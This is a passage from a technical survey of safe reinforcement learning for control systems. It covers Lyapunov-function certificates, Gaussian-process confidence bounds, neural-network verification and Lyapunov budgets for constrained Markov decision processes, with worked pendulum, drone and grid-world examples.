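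Repeatedly replacing the policy is also a form of switching. It is safe here because the same V certifies every policy, so V is a common Lyapunov function wherever the policies' certified regions overlap.

The safety theorem makes these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and the learner observes its full state.
- The physics model, its unknown error and every policy are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input.
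- With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence intervals contain the true dynamics at every state and action and after every update.
- The designer supplies the Lyapunov function, whose slope is zero only at the target. (Learning this function is a separate problem.)
- The designer supplies an initial policy and a small set S₀ around the target in which that policy stabilises the system.

Kushwaha and Biron consider the last assumption a drawback of the approach. The 2016 version also requires that the target be an equilibrium of the true system and that the learner can measure the state's rate of change with bounded noise.

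Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every level set that the method certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy it was computed for. This probability applies to the whole learning process at once. All the certificates are correct if the intervals contain the true dynamics, but any of them may be wrong otherwise.

### From grid points to a whole region

A continuous region has infinitely many states, so the method tests the points of a grid and requires V to fall by an extra margin there. The margin covers the states in between. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the margin is

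L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)·τ,

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

For the running example with u = 0 and θ at most 1.5, L_V is 1.155, L_f is 2 and L_π is 0 on the region |x| ≤ 0.577, so the margin is 3.46τ. With grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the margin is 0.017. Every point from 0.16 to 0.56 passes, so the certified region ends at about 0.56 instead of 0.577. With points 0.05 apart, the margin rises to 0.087, which exceeds the guaranteed fall in V at every state, so no point passes.

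Points within 0.16 of the target fail even on the finer grid, because V is so small there that it does not decrease by the full margin. The initial set S₀ has to cover them.

### What the practical algorithm gives up

A further theorem promises that the region will actually grow. It assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified region, that it chooses from a finite set of actions, and that large measurement errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution. It also assumes a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the model error. This norm, named after reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. The theorem then sets

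β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about the dynamics.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner remains safe and, after finitely many measurements, has explored at least as much as an idealised learner that knows the effect of each safe action on V to within ε. The number of measurements required grows with the number of state-action pairs on the grid that the idealised learner could safely explore. With two state variables, 4 million such pairs, ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and L_V = 1, the formula gives more than 100 billion measurements.

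The implemented algorithm keeps the safety argument but not this exploration guarantee. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable, so the algorithm improves the policy by gradient descent and then checks how large its certified region is. It could get stuck with a small one. The algorithm also tries only actions close to those of the current policy, and it extends safety to new states using the Gaussian process directly instead of the slower Lipschitz argument used in the theorem.

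### The pendulum experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated a pendulum balancing upright, with a motor too weak to recover it from beyond 30 degrees. Their physics model ignored friction and put the mass at 0.10 kilograms instead of 0.15. The region of attraction computed from this model alone included states from which the pendulum would fall. The learner started with a region covering angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, it had certified a larger region that still lay inside the true region of attraction.

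In the 2017 experiment, the policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, and the initial physics model again ignored friction and underestimated the pendulum's mass. The initial policy worked only in a small region and performed poorly. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably but remained inside the true region, and the policy controlled the pendulum much better. The pendulum never fell during learning.

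These results show that the method can work with very little data, but they come from simulations of one kind of system with two state variables. Both experiments also fixed the confidence intervals at two standard deviations instead of computing β from a bound B.

### The cost of the grid

As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, the grid soon becomes too large as state variables are added. With 200 points per dimension, it has 40,000 points for a pendulum's two state variables and 6.4 × 10¹³ for a system with six. At a million checks per second, checking the larger grid would take about two years, and the learner has to repeat the check whenever the policy changes. Halving the spacing to reduce the margin multiplies the number of points in six dimensions by 64. The learner can keep using its last certified policy while it waits, according to the 2017 paper.

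Several recent methods reduce the number of states to check. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a layered grid whose cells triple in width with each layer away from the target. In six dimensions, if the region is 243 times as wide as the small cube left out at its centre, a uniform grid of cubes that size needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ cells, while the layered grid starts with about 3,600. Each cell that needs refining splits into 729 smaller ones, so the final number may be much higher. The starting number still grows exponentially with the dimension, to about 17 billion for twenty state variables.

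Another option is to check the descent condition over whole boxes of states, which removes the need for a Lipschitz margin between points. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do this with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. But its condition is written for known dynamics, so a designer who is still learning them would have to include the model's error in the check.

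*SCORE* (2026) searches at random for states where V might fail to fall, instead of checking exhaustively, and then certifies the region using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. The procedure finished within a ten-minute limit on a system with 500 state variables. That system was an easy test because it was linear, and a computer can decide whether a known linear system is stable from its matrix alone. The certificate is also statistical, so the search could miss a small region where V does not fall.

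#### Checking only the current state

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid. It assumes a known linear model that a standard controller can stabilise, and uses a Gaussian process to learn the rest of the dynamics. At each step, the method looks for an action that makes V fall at the current state for all dynamics in the interval, by solving a small optimisation problem. These problems are quick to solve, and their size does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

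However, the proof does not establish the theorem's claim that the next state will also have an action that makes V fall. It shows only that V falls at the next step, which keeps the state inside its current level set. The next state might lie where the model has little data and a wide interval, so that no permitted action meets the descent condition. The optimisation can then relax the condition at a penalty, but V may rise. A designer could fix this by verifying that every state in a level set has a suitable action, but would then face the problem of checking a whole region again. Tonini and colleagues tested the method in simulations with two and three state variables.

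#### Sampling possible dynamics

A Gaussian process can also generate whole functions at random, each a possible version of the dynamics. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, proved that a finite number of such samples is enough to enclose the states that the true system could reach. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies a related result to limits on expected cost, by requiring the policy to meet a tightened limit in every sampled version. To be confident that at least one of M samples is close to the truth, the designer needs

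M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where d is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and an illustrative φ of 3, this is about 3,300 samples for two state variables and 4 billion for six. The exponential growth has moved from the grid to the samples. In the paper's experiments, far fewer samples were enough to obtain safe policies, but with so few the theorem no longer applies. For larger systems, the method replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks.

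#### Processing more data

Exact Gaussian processes are slow to train on large data sets because training time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the process with a finite set of trigonometric functions and adds the approximation error to the confidence interval. The method still needs a bound on the RKHS norm.

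Neural networks can handle more data, but there is no comparable theorem about their intervals. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) tested one on a simulated pendulum. Retraining the network on a larger data set sometimes increased its uncertainty in places where it had been confident, which shrank the safe region. After they added a penalty for such increases, along with other safeguards, the region grew until the network had about 90,000 data points, then stopped short of its greatest possible size. The Gaussian process in the 2017 experiment needed only 50 measurements to enlarge its region, although it started from a fuller physics model.

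### When the confidence intervals are wrong

All these certificates depend on the intervals containing the true dynamics. An interval of two standard deviations misses a Gaussian value 4.6% of the time, which on a grid of 40,000 points means about 1,800 misses on average, even with a perfectly chosen kernel. The misses tend to cluster, so one run may have none and another may have thousands. The 2017 paper states that its intervals of two standard deviations contain the true dynamics with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together.

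Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found the same shortcut in safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses Gaussian processes to tune a controller's settings without trying dangerous ones. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the field's most popular family of algorithms had replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually the constant 2, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, the resulting intervals could miss the true function by a significant amount even in easy cases. Valid intervals were only slightly wider and kept the algorithm safe when the bound B was correct, but when B was too small, significant safety violations followed.

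Engineers have no established way to obtain B. They may know a motor's maximum torque or a vehicle's mass, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that such knowledge does not translate into a bound on an RKHS norm. Two recent papers estimate the norm from data instead:

- *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) generates random functions and uses their norms to overestimate the true one with high probability. This requires the true norm to behave like another draw from the same distribution, which is hard to check for a single real system.
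- *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) extrapolates from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate. It needs noise-free samples and safe access to the function everywhere, so it suits functions that a computer can evaluate better than a robot that is still exploring.

When B is available, better formulas make the intervals more useful. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives new bounds and compares them with older ones in a simulated safe-control task, where the controller had the lowest success rate with one of the older bounds.

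A badly chosen kernel can also make the intervals far too narrow. Tonini and colleagues fitted several kernels to a simple system whose unknown part was the square of one state variable. A common family of smooth kernels explained about 91% of the variance, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have had to be about 4.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. A rougher kernel achieved 74.5% coverage, and a quadratic kernel, which matched the true function's form, came close to 95%.

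They correct this by widening the intervals until at least 95% of a held-out set of measurements falls inside. This fixes the average coverage where the learner already has data, but the safety theorem requires coverage at every state at once, including the states just beyond the data that the learner would explore next.

Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the RKHS norm from the safety argument and using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound, which an engineer can often derive from physics or an accurate simulator. The Gaussian process is then used only to choose where to sample next, so its errors cannot make the search unsafe. However, the certified region expands more slowly under these weaker assumptions. If the designer in the running example knew only that the slope of the cubic term stays below 2 beyond the original region, the readings at 0.55 and −0.55 would extend the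 certified region from 0.577 to 0.611. Knowing the cubic form extended it to 0.674.

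## Where the Lyapunov function comes from

The methods described so far that use a Lyapunov function to restrict or certify a learner require the designer to supply it. This is hard because no general method produces one for nonlinear systems. Under mild conditions, every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function, but the theorems that prove this rarely give a usable formula.

The usual proof builds the function from the system's future states. In discrete time, V(x) can be the sum of the squared distances from the target at the current step and every later one. One step later, the first term is no longer in the sum, so V has fallen by exactly that term. In the running example with u = 0, the sum is about 2.77 at x = 0.7 and 2.28 at the next state, 0.693, a drop of 0.49, which is the square of 0.7.

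To evaluate this sum, the designer has to know the whole trajectory from x, including whether it converges, which V was supposed to prove. A simulation gives the value at only one starting state. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, uses a neural network to approximate the continuous-time version, an integral along the trajectory. The designer must then prove separately that the network's output is a Lyapunov function.

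### Energy and linear controllers

A candidate sometimes comes from physics. In Perkins and Barto's pendulum task, V was the energy the pendulum still needed to reach the target. The designer has to recognise a quantity that the controller always moves in the right direction. Friction drains energy from any passive machine, but the machine then comes to rest at the bottom of its swing, which may not be the target.

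A linear model of the system near its target yields a function without any such insight. Suppose a trolley has position p and speed v, and a motor adds u to the speed at each step:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t),  v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

The controller u = −0.25p − v takes the state (1, 0) to (1, −0.25) and then to (0.75, −0.25). The obvious candidate, p² + v², fails at once because it rises from 1 to 1.0625. So let V = ap² + 2bpv + cv² and require it to fall by 27(p² + v²) at every step, where the factor 27 merely keeps the answer in whole numbers. Substituting the next state and comparing coefficients gives three linear equations:

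- −0.5b + 0.0625c = −27
- 2a − 2.5b = 0
- a − c = −27

The solution is V = 85p² + 136pv + 112v². It is positive everywhere except at zero because 85 × 112 exceeds 68², and it falls from 85 to 58 to 29.3 along the trajectory above. V equals 27 times the sum of all future values of p² + v². So for linear systems, the construction from the existence proof does give a formula, and a computer can solve the equations for hundreds of variables. The linear–quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design method, produces a controller and a matching quadratic V in a single calculation.

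If the real system is nonlinear, this V still decreases in some neighbourhood of the target, but the calculation does not give the size of that neighbourhood. In the running example, V = x² comes from the linear part, 0.5x, but the region ends at 0.707 because of the cubic term.

### Polynomial search

When the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for V and prove the descent condition over a region at the same time. Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative. Sum-of-squares programming therefore searches for a V whose decrease can be written as a sum of squares, which is a convex optimisation problem that reliable software can solve.

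In the running example with u = 0 and V = x², the decrease in one step is

x² − (0.5x + x³)² = (0.5 − x²)(1.5x² + x⁴).

The first factor is positive exactly when |x| is below √0.5, and the second is a sum of squares. This proves descent over the whole region of attraction without checking points on a grid.

The optimisation problem grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, it involves a 10 × 10 matrix for two state variables and a 455 × 455 matrix for twelve. Some stable systems also have no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole state space. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a known example in which x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that this system is stable, but a search among polynomials would never find it. On a bounded region, a polynomial can be enough. In the paper's tests,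 an existing tool that searches for polynomials certified a box from −10 to 10 in both variables within 12 seconds, but ran out of time when x ranged from −100 to 100.

### Training a neural network

A neural network can represent functions of almost any shape, and training it requires only the ability to compute the next state. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) adapted the level sets of such a function to the region of attraction of a given controller. A year later, Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced neural Lyapunov control, which trains the controller and V together. It minimises a loss called the Lyapunov risk, the average over sampled states of

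max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²,

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory and the target is at 0. Each term penalises a violation of one condition in the definition of a Lyapunov function. However, a network that outputs zero everywhere also has zero loss. Later methods therefore demand a minimum rate of decrease, or use a network that is positive away from the target whatever its weights.

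Most methods since then train V in a loop. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe a complete version for systems with known dynamics:

1. Train the controller network to imitate an LQR controller. Starting from random weights often fails, because the system is then unstable and no V can fit it.
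2. Train V for this controller on sampled states.
3. Train both together. Every few rounds, start from random states and follow the gradient towards states where V rises the most. Add any violations to the training data.
4. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a violation, add that state to the data and return to step 3.

The gradient search in step 3 is fast but can miss violations. The verifier is slow, but when it succeeds, the region it checked contains no violations. On a simulated pendulum, an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds of verification on average, while a network with built-in quadratic bounds on V needed one.

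### Passing at every sample and failing in between

Suppose a learned controller in the running example is meant to cancel the cubic term, so that each step halves the state. The network does this almost everywhere but adds a narrow bump to the next state. The bump is zero up to x = 0.51, rises linearly to 0.4 at x = 0.55 and returns to zero at x = 0.59. Three neurons can produce this shape.

A designer who tests V = x² at every multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1 finds that it falls to a quarter of its value at all 20 nonzero points, but V does not fall everywhere between them. The state 0.55 moves to 0.675, which raises V from 0.303 to 0.456, and a system that starts at about 0.537 stays there.

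V fails to fall on 1.25% of the range, so in one dimension a few hundred random samples would probably find this flaw. In six dimensions, a flaw that spans 1.25% of the range in each dimension fills only 4 × 10⁻¹² of the volume, and a million random samples would have about a four in a million chance of hitting it.

Something similar happens in practice. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested networks that had completed only the first of two training stages, for a cart with a pole and for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Every network passed the test on simulated trajectories, but for every one a gradient search found states where V rises. A rise in V invalidates the proof, though it does not make the controller unstable.

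### A penalty in the training loss

The weakest use of a learned Lyapunov function is as a penalty that steers the policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) adds such a penalty to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Earlier methods that learned V directly could use only data from the current policy, which made them slow. Gill and Constantiescu instead learn a function L that depends on the action as well as the state. For a recorded step from s to s′ under action a, they compare L(s, a) with L(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in s′. This lets them reuse data that older policies collected.

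The policy's loss then includes β·max(0, L̇ + μ), where L̇ is the estimated rate of change of L, μ is the required rate of decrease and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if L falls at a rate of at least μ. Otherwise, training trades the penalty off against the reward, so the policy may still increase L if the reward is high enough.

On a simulated pendulum, with ten training runs per method, their algorithm reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. Its Lyapunov function also violated the descent condition less often than those of two rival methods, though some violations remained. On a simulated drone with 13 state variables, their second algorithm learned faster than the closest competitor and ended with a similar reward. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the method lacks theoretical support and that they have not tried it on hardware.

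### A statistical guarantee from finitely many runs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, aim to guarantee stability without using a model. Their theorem concerns mean square stability, in which the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero. The designer records M trajectories of T steps each and computes one average from them. If the average is low enough, the system is stable with a probability that approaches 1 as M and T grow.

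Let c(s) be the squared distance from the target, capped at C, and let L be a learned function that lies between α₁c(s) and α₂c(s). The theorem requires that

- the average of L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s) over all recorded steps is at most −ε;
- T is at least ((α₂ + α₃)C/ε)^(1/(1−r)), where r is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the distribution of states settles down.

These two conditions contradict each other, so the theorem never applies. Along one trajectory, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first. Since L is never negative and never exceeds α₂C, its average fall per step is at most α₂C/T, so ε cannot be larger than that. But the condition on T is equivalent to ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)C·Tʳ/T, and the right-hand side is always more than α₂C/T. Recording longer trajectories does not help, because it lowers the largest possible ε.

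With the experiment's settings (ε = 0.0001, C = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005), the second condition requires more than 150,000 steps per trajectory, but Han and colleagues used 250. Their learning algorithm may still be useful. In simulation, it brought a cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, whereas a standard algorithm left the cart drifting and the pole swinging. But this evidence comes from a few trajectories and isn't backed by a guarantee.

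Finitely many runs can support a weaker claim about the share of starting states that fail. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories of a drone with 12 state variables, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent random draws, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such starts fail in the simulator. Longer gradient searches on the same drone often still found states where V rose, so the learned function did not prove that the drone always converges.

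### Proof over a whole region

Most formal verifiers check whole boxes of states instead of individual points. For each box, they compute an upper bound on the change in V. If the bound is negative, the box passes. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and checks each part.

In the example with the bump, every state between 0.6 and 0.7 moves to 0.35 or less, so V falls from at least 0.36 to at most 0.123 and the box passes. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the next state could be as high as 0.7, so the verifier has to split the box. After further splits, it reaches the box from 0.54 to 0.56, where V is at most 0.314 at the current state and at least 0.324 at the next state, so every state in this box violates the descent condition, including many that lie between the designer's samples.

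Yarbrough and colleagues avoid some of the splitting by using a network that is linear on each of many polyhedral pieces. On each piece, V is positive if it is positive at the corners, and only the system's nonlinearity makes the descent check difficult. They also prove that verifying such a function is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Training can make a certificate easier to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the verifier's upper bounds in the loss, which trains the network to satisfy the condition on whole boxes of states instead of at single points. Training also splits the boxes that fail, and the verifier later starts from the final set of boxes. For the paper's largest system, this reduced verification time from more than 12 hours to 0.8 hours.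 *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Once the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid without separate verification.

The table gives results for systems with known dynamics. Shi and colleagues report the certified region of attraction, and each percentage is the volume of that region relative to the volume of the box they searched.

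| System | State variables | Work | What the proof covers | Training and proof | Final proof alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Shi and colleagues | 88% of the box | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Shi and colleagues | 8% of the box | 49 min | 2.7 s |
| Cart and pole, continuous time | 4 | Li and colleagues | Region of volume 306 | over 21 h | 21 h |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Descent over a given box | 53 min | 2.4 min |
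| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Shi and colleagues | 1% of the box | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| The same drone, estimating its state | 8 | Shi and colleagues | 0.1% of the box | 2.8 h | 0.8 h |
| Epidemic in ten connected groups | 10 | Yarbrough and colleagues | Descent over a given box | 77 s | 3 s |

The number of variables does not predict difficulty well. The robot arm has four variables and took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model, which has ten but has simple equations and no neural controller.

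Comparing volumes in many dimensions can also mislead. For the drone with eight variables, Shi and colleagues certified a region 164 times as large as the best earlier one, from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). If both regions had the same shape, the new one would be only 1.9 times as wide. Similarly, the 0.1% in the table corresponds to a box about 43% as wide as the original in every direction.

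Verifying that V decreases throughout a box shows only that the largest level set of V that fits inside the box is part of the region of attraction. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum experiments, this level set covered on average 23% of the verified box for their best network and 10% for a quadratic V. They then enlarged the box without retraining until verification failed, which brought the average area of the level set to 821 for the network and 324 for the quadratic. On a path-tracking task, however, the quadratic function ended with an area of 56 and the best network with 24. A designer should therefore try a quadratic function first, at least for systems with two state variables like these.

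#### What the proofs leave out

Most verifiers skip a small neighbourhood of the target, where rounding errors swamp the tiny decrease in V. In the tools Yarbrough and colleagues compared, the radius of this gap ranged from about 0.1 down to 0.000001 in their own tool. A proof with a gap may establish that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges. Liu closes the gap by taking a function proved to work near the target and multiplying it by the exponential of a neural network that is zero at the target. The product then decreases in some neighbourhood of the target whatever the network's weights. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also certifies convergence all the way to the target.

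The proof also applies only to the equations given to the verifier. Shi and colleagues treat time as a series of discrete steps, which makes verification much easier, while Li and colleagues keep it continuous. For the drone with six variables, Li and colleagues could prove only that the system never leaves one level set, and the proof took 58 hours. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so a successful proof applies only to the approximation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for some model error by learning robust control Lyapunov functions, which tolerate disturbances up to a limit that depends on the state. Its verifier succeeded on six simulated systems, but the computation required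 grows rapidly with the number of variables.

Mistakes in the set-up can also invalidate a published guarantee. Li and colleagues note that neural Lyapunov control did not force the controller to hold the system still at the target, so the target might not be an equilibrium and the claim of convergence was unsound. Shi and colleagues write that earlier work had reported a controller for a vertical take-off aircraft, but other researchers later found an error in the code, and training no longer worked once it was fixed.

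### Does a learned function replace a known safe policy?

A learner that trains in simulation doesn't need a safe policy, but many methods still begin with a working controller because training fails without one. Li and colleagues found that the loop of finding counterexamples and retraining never succeeded on its own for the cart and pole or the planar drone. Their method therefore first simulates trajectories to estimate the boundary of the region of attraction, then trains on states from both sides of it. Other methods start from an LQR controller, which is easy to obtain because it can be computed from the accurate model that the proof already requires.

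Learning V on the real system is risky because V becomes a certificate only after training and verification, and until then nothing prevents the policy from driving the machine into a wall. Han and colleagues' algorithm uses no model, so it could in principle learn on hardware, but in their simulation each training run ended when the pole tilted by more than 20 degrees. On a real machine, the pole would fall each time. Gill and Constantiescu's method can reuse old data, which reduces the number of new trials but does not make them safe.

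Recorded data can take the place of a hand-written model. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a verifier certified a neural controller that holds a simulated iron ball at a set height. But an unstable machine may not run long enough to provide such data unless a controller already keeps it stable.

Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid when a policy visits states that differ from those in its training data. A policy that keeps learning after verification loses its certificate in any case, so it is safer to freeze the verified controller and use it as the fallback policy while a second policy learns on the machine. The known safe policy then comes from simulation, provided that the proof allowed for the difference between the model and the machine.

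## Lyapunov functions for limits on expected cost

When the requirement is a limit on expected total cost, a known safe policy directly supplies a suitable Lyapunov function, whereas a stability proof requires finding one. Chow and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 for constrained Markov decision processes. In such a process, each state s has a cost c(s) ≥ 0, and a policy is permitted if its expected total cost from the starting state s₀ is at most a limit d.

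The limit is hard to enforce one action at a time because no single action determines whether it is met. Whether a robot can cross an obstacle now and stay within the limit depends on how many it will probably cross later, which depends on a policy that is still changing.

A crude solution is to divide the limit equally among the steps. In Chow and colleagues' main test, a robot crosses a grid in at most 200 moves and may pass over up to 5 obstacles on average. An equal division allows an expected cost of 0.025 per move, so no move may have more than a 2.5% chance of landing on an obstacle. But 5% of moves go in a random direction. If all four directions are equally likely, a robot with obstacles on three sides has at least a 3.75% chance of landing on one, so no action is allowed there.

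The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost times a multiplier λ from the reward. *SGPC* (2026) describes its standard form, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. λ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. It therefore responds to violations after they happen, and the method guarantees the limit only once training has converged.

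### An allowance for every step

Suppose that a known safe policy B, starting from state s, has an expected future cost of C(s) and takes N(s) more steps on average. Chow and colleagues add an allowance ε ≥ 0 for each of those steps:

L(s) = C(s) + εN(s).

L(s) works as a budget for the rest of the run. In each state, the learner may use any action, or any random mixture of actions, that satisfies

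c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s),

where s′ is the next state. The budget must therefore fall, on average, by at least the cost of the current step. Policy B satisfies this with ε to spare, so the learner may move to states where L is, on average, up to ε higher than where B would have led.

To prove that every such policy meets the limit, we apply the inequality repeatedly along a run:

L(s₀) ≥ c(s₀) + E[L(s₁)] ≥ E[c(s₀) + c(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)] ≥ …

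After any number of steps, L(s₀) is at least the expected cost so far plus the expected value of L in the state reached. Since L is never negative, the expected total cost cannot exceed L(s₀). It remains to make L(s₀) at most d, and the largest constant allowance that does so is

ε = (d − C(s₀)) / N(s₀),

which is the slack divided by the expected number of steps.

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5, and a known safe policy B has an expected cost of 2 over 10 expected steps. Then ε is 0.3 and L(s₀) is exactly 5. If the starting state has zero cost, B leads to states where L averages 4.7. A shortcut that crosses one more obstacle leads to a state where L is 5.7. The learner can't always take the shortcut, but it may take it with probability 0.3 and follow B otherwise, because the average L of the next state is then 0.7 × 4.7 + 0.3 × 5.7 = 5, which doesn't exceed L(s₀).

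If B's expected cost is already 5, then ε is 0 and L equals C. The learner can still choose the faster of two routes that are equally clear of obstacles. It can also mix an action that is riskier than B's with one that is less risky, as long as the average risk does not rise. If B already has the lowest possible cost, the learner can choose only actions that tie with B's.

### What a limit on the average leaves open

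In states without a cost, L must not rise on average, but it does not have to fall. Unlike a stability certificate, it therefore does not prove that the system approaches any particular state or region. For example, a policy that wanders through cost-free states until time runs out satisfies the inequality. The method either assumes that every run ends or discounts later costs.

L can also jump within a single run, for example when a stray move puts the robot among obstacles. Because the limit d applies to the average cost, it guarantees only that a single run has a probability of at most 1/k of costing at least kd.

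The policy also does not account for the cost already accumulated in a run. The permitted actions depend only on the current state, so a run that has accumulated a cost of 20 is allowed the same actions in that state as a run that has accumulated none. To limit the cost of individual runs, a designer would have to include the accumulated cost in the state.

### Safe policy iteration

Chow and colleagues turn the inequality into a learning algorithm by repeating three steps:

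1. Calculate C and N for the current policy, and from them ε and L.
2. In each state, find the mixture of actions with the highest expected future reward among those that satisfy the inequality.
3. Treat the result as the new known safe policy.

Step 2 is a small linear program in each state, because the reward and the inequality are both linear in the action probabilities. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence meets the limit and that the expected reward never falls. A variant called safe value iteration updates the reward estimates without fully evaluating each policy, and its policies also meet the limit at every iteration.

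However, the algorithm can get stuck below the best permitted policy. Suppose that a run consists of two decisions, that the learner can take a risk at each for a cost of 1, and that the limit is 1. The first risk earns a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 1. (Here the cost depends on the action, which does not affect the argument.) If the known safe policy takes neither risk, ε is 0.5, and the first update takes each risk half the time. This uses up the slack and earns 5.5 on average. Now ε is 0, and the inequality prevents the learner from taking the first risk more often, even if it gave up the second. The best policy takes only the first risk and earns 10. The Lagrangian method finds this policy with any λ between 1 and 10.

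Chow and colleagues give a condition under which the allowed set does contain an optimal policy. It uses an allowance that varies with how far B differs from that policy in each state, and it requires the difference to be small. If a run has at most T steps and no step costs more than 1, the optimal policy may shift at most a fraction

(d − C(s₀)) / (2T²)

of B's probability to other actions in any state. With a slack of 3 and T = 10, this is 1.5%. In the grid, where T is 200 and the slack is at most 5, it is about 0.006%. The known safe policy must therefore be nearly optimal already, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check without knowing the optimal policy.

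The allowance can also vary between states, chosen to maximise its total. The solution puts all of it into the state that B visits least. If B reaches that state once in 1,000 runs, a slack of 3 becomes an allowance of 3,000 there and zero in every other state. The deep-learning versions use a constant allowance instead.

### Where neural networks break the proof

The exact algorithm needs the transition probabilities and a table of all states. For problems where these are unavailable, Chow and colleagues developed safe DQN, based on deep Q-learning, and safe DPI, an approximate form of policy iteration. Both algorithms train separate critics for the reward, the cost and the number of remaining steps. They solve for the permitted action probabilities at recorded states, then train a policy network to imitate the solutions.

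An error in the cost critic can make the allowance too large. Suppose the critic estimates that B costs 2 when it really costs 4. In the example with 10 steps, ε is then 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the true L(s₀) is 7, above the limit of 5. The policy network can add further error by imitating imperfectly. If it breaks the inequality by 0.02 in every state, then by the same argument along a run, this can add 4 to the expected cost over 200 steps. The next iteration then uses this policy as the known safe policy, even if it is unsafe.

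Networks also tend to be overconfident about observations unlike those in their training data. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) adds an ensemble of networks that estimates the probability of a constraint violation, and selects the action estimated to be safest. This reduces reliance on one network's estimate but doesn't restore the proof.

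### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for reaching its destination and −1 for each move, and each step on an obstacle added 1 to the constrained cost. They averaged each result over 20 trials.

In the experiments with known transition probabilities, the share of squares with obstacles ranged from 0 to 50%. Safe policy iteration always met the cost limit and performed well. Safe value iteration also met the limit, but numerical problems lowered its reward when there were many obstacles. The method that divides the limit equally and another conservative method hardly improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common.

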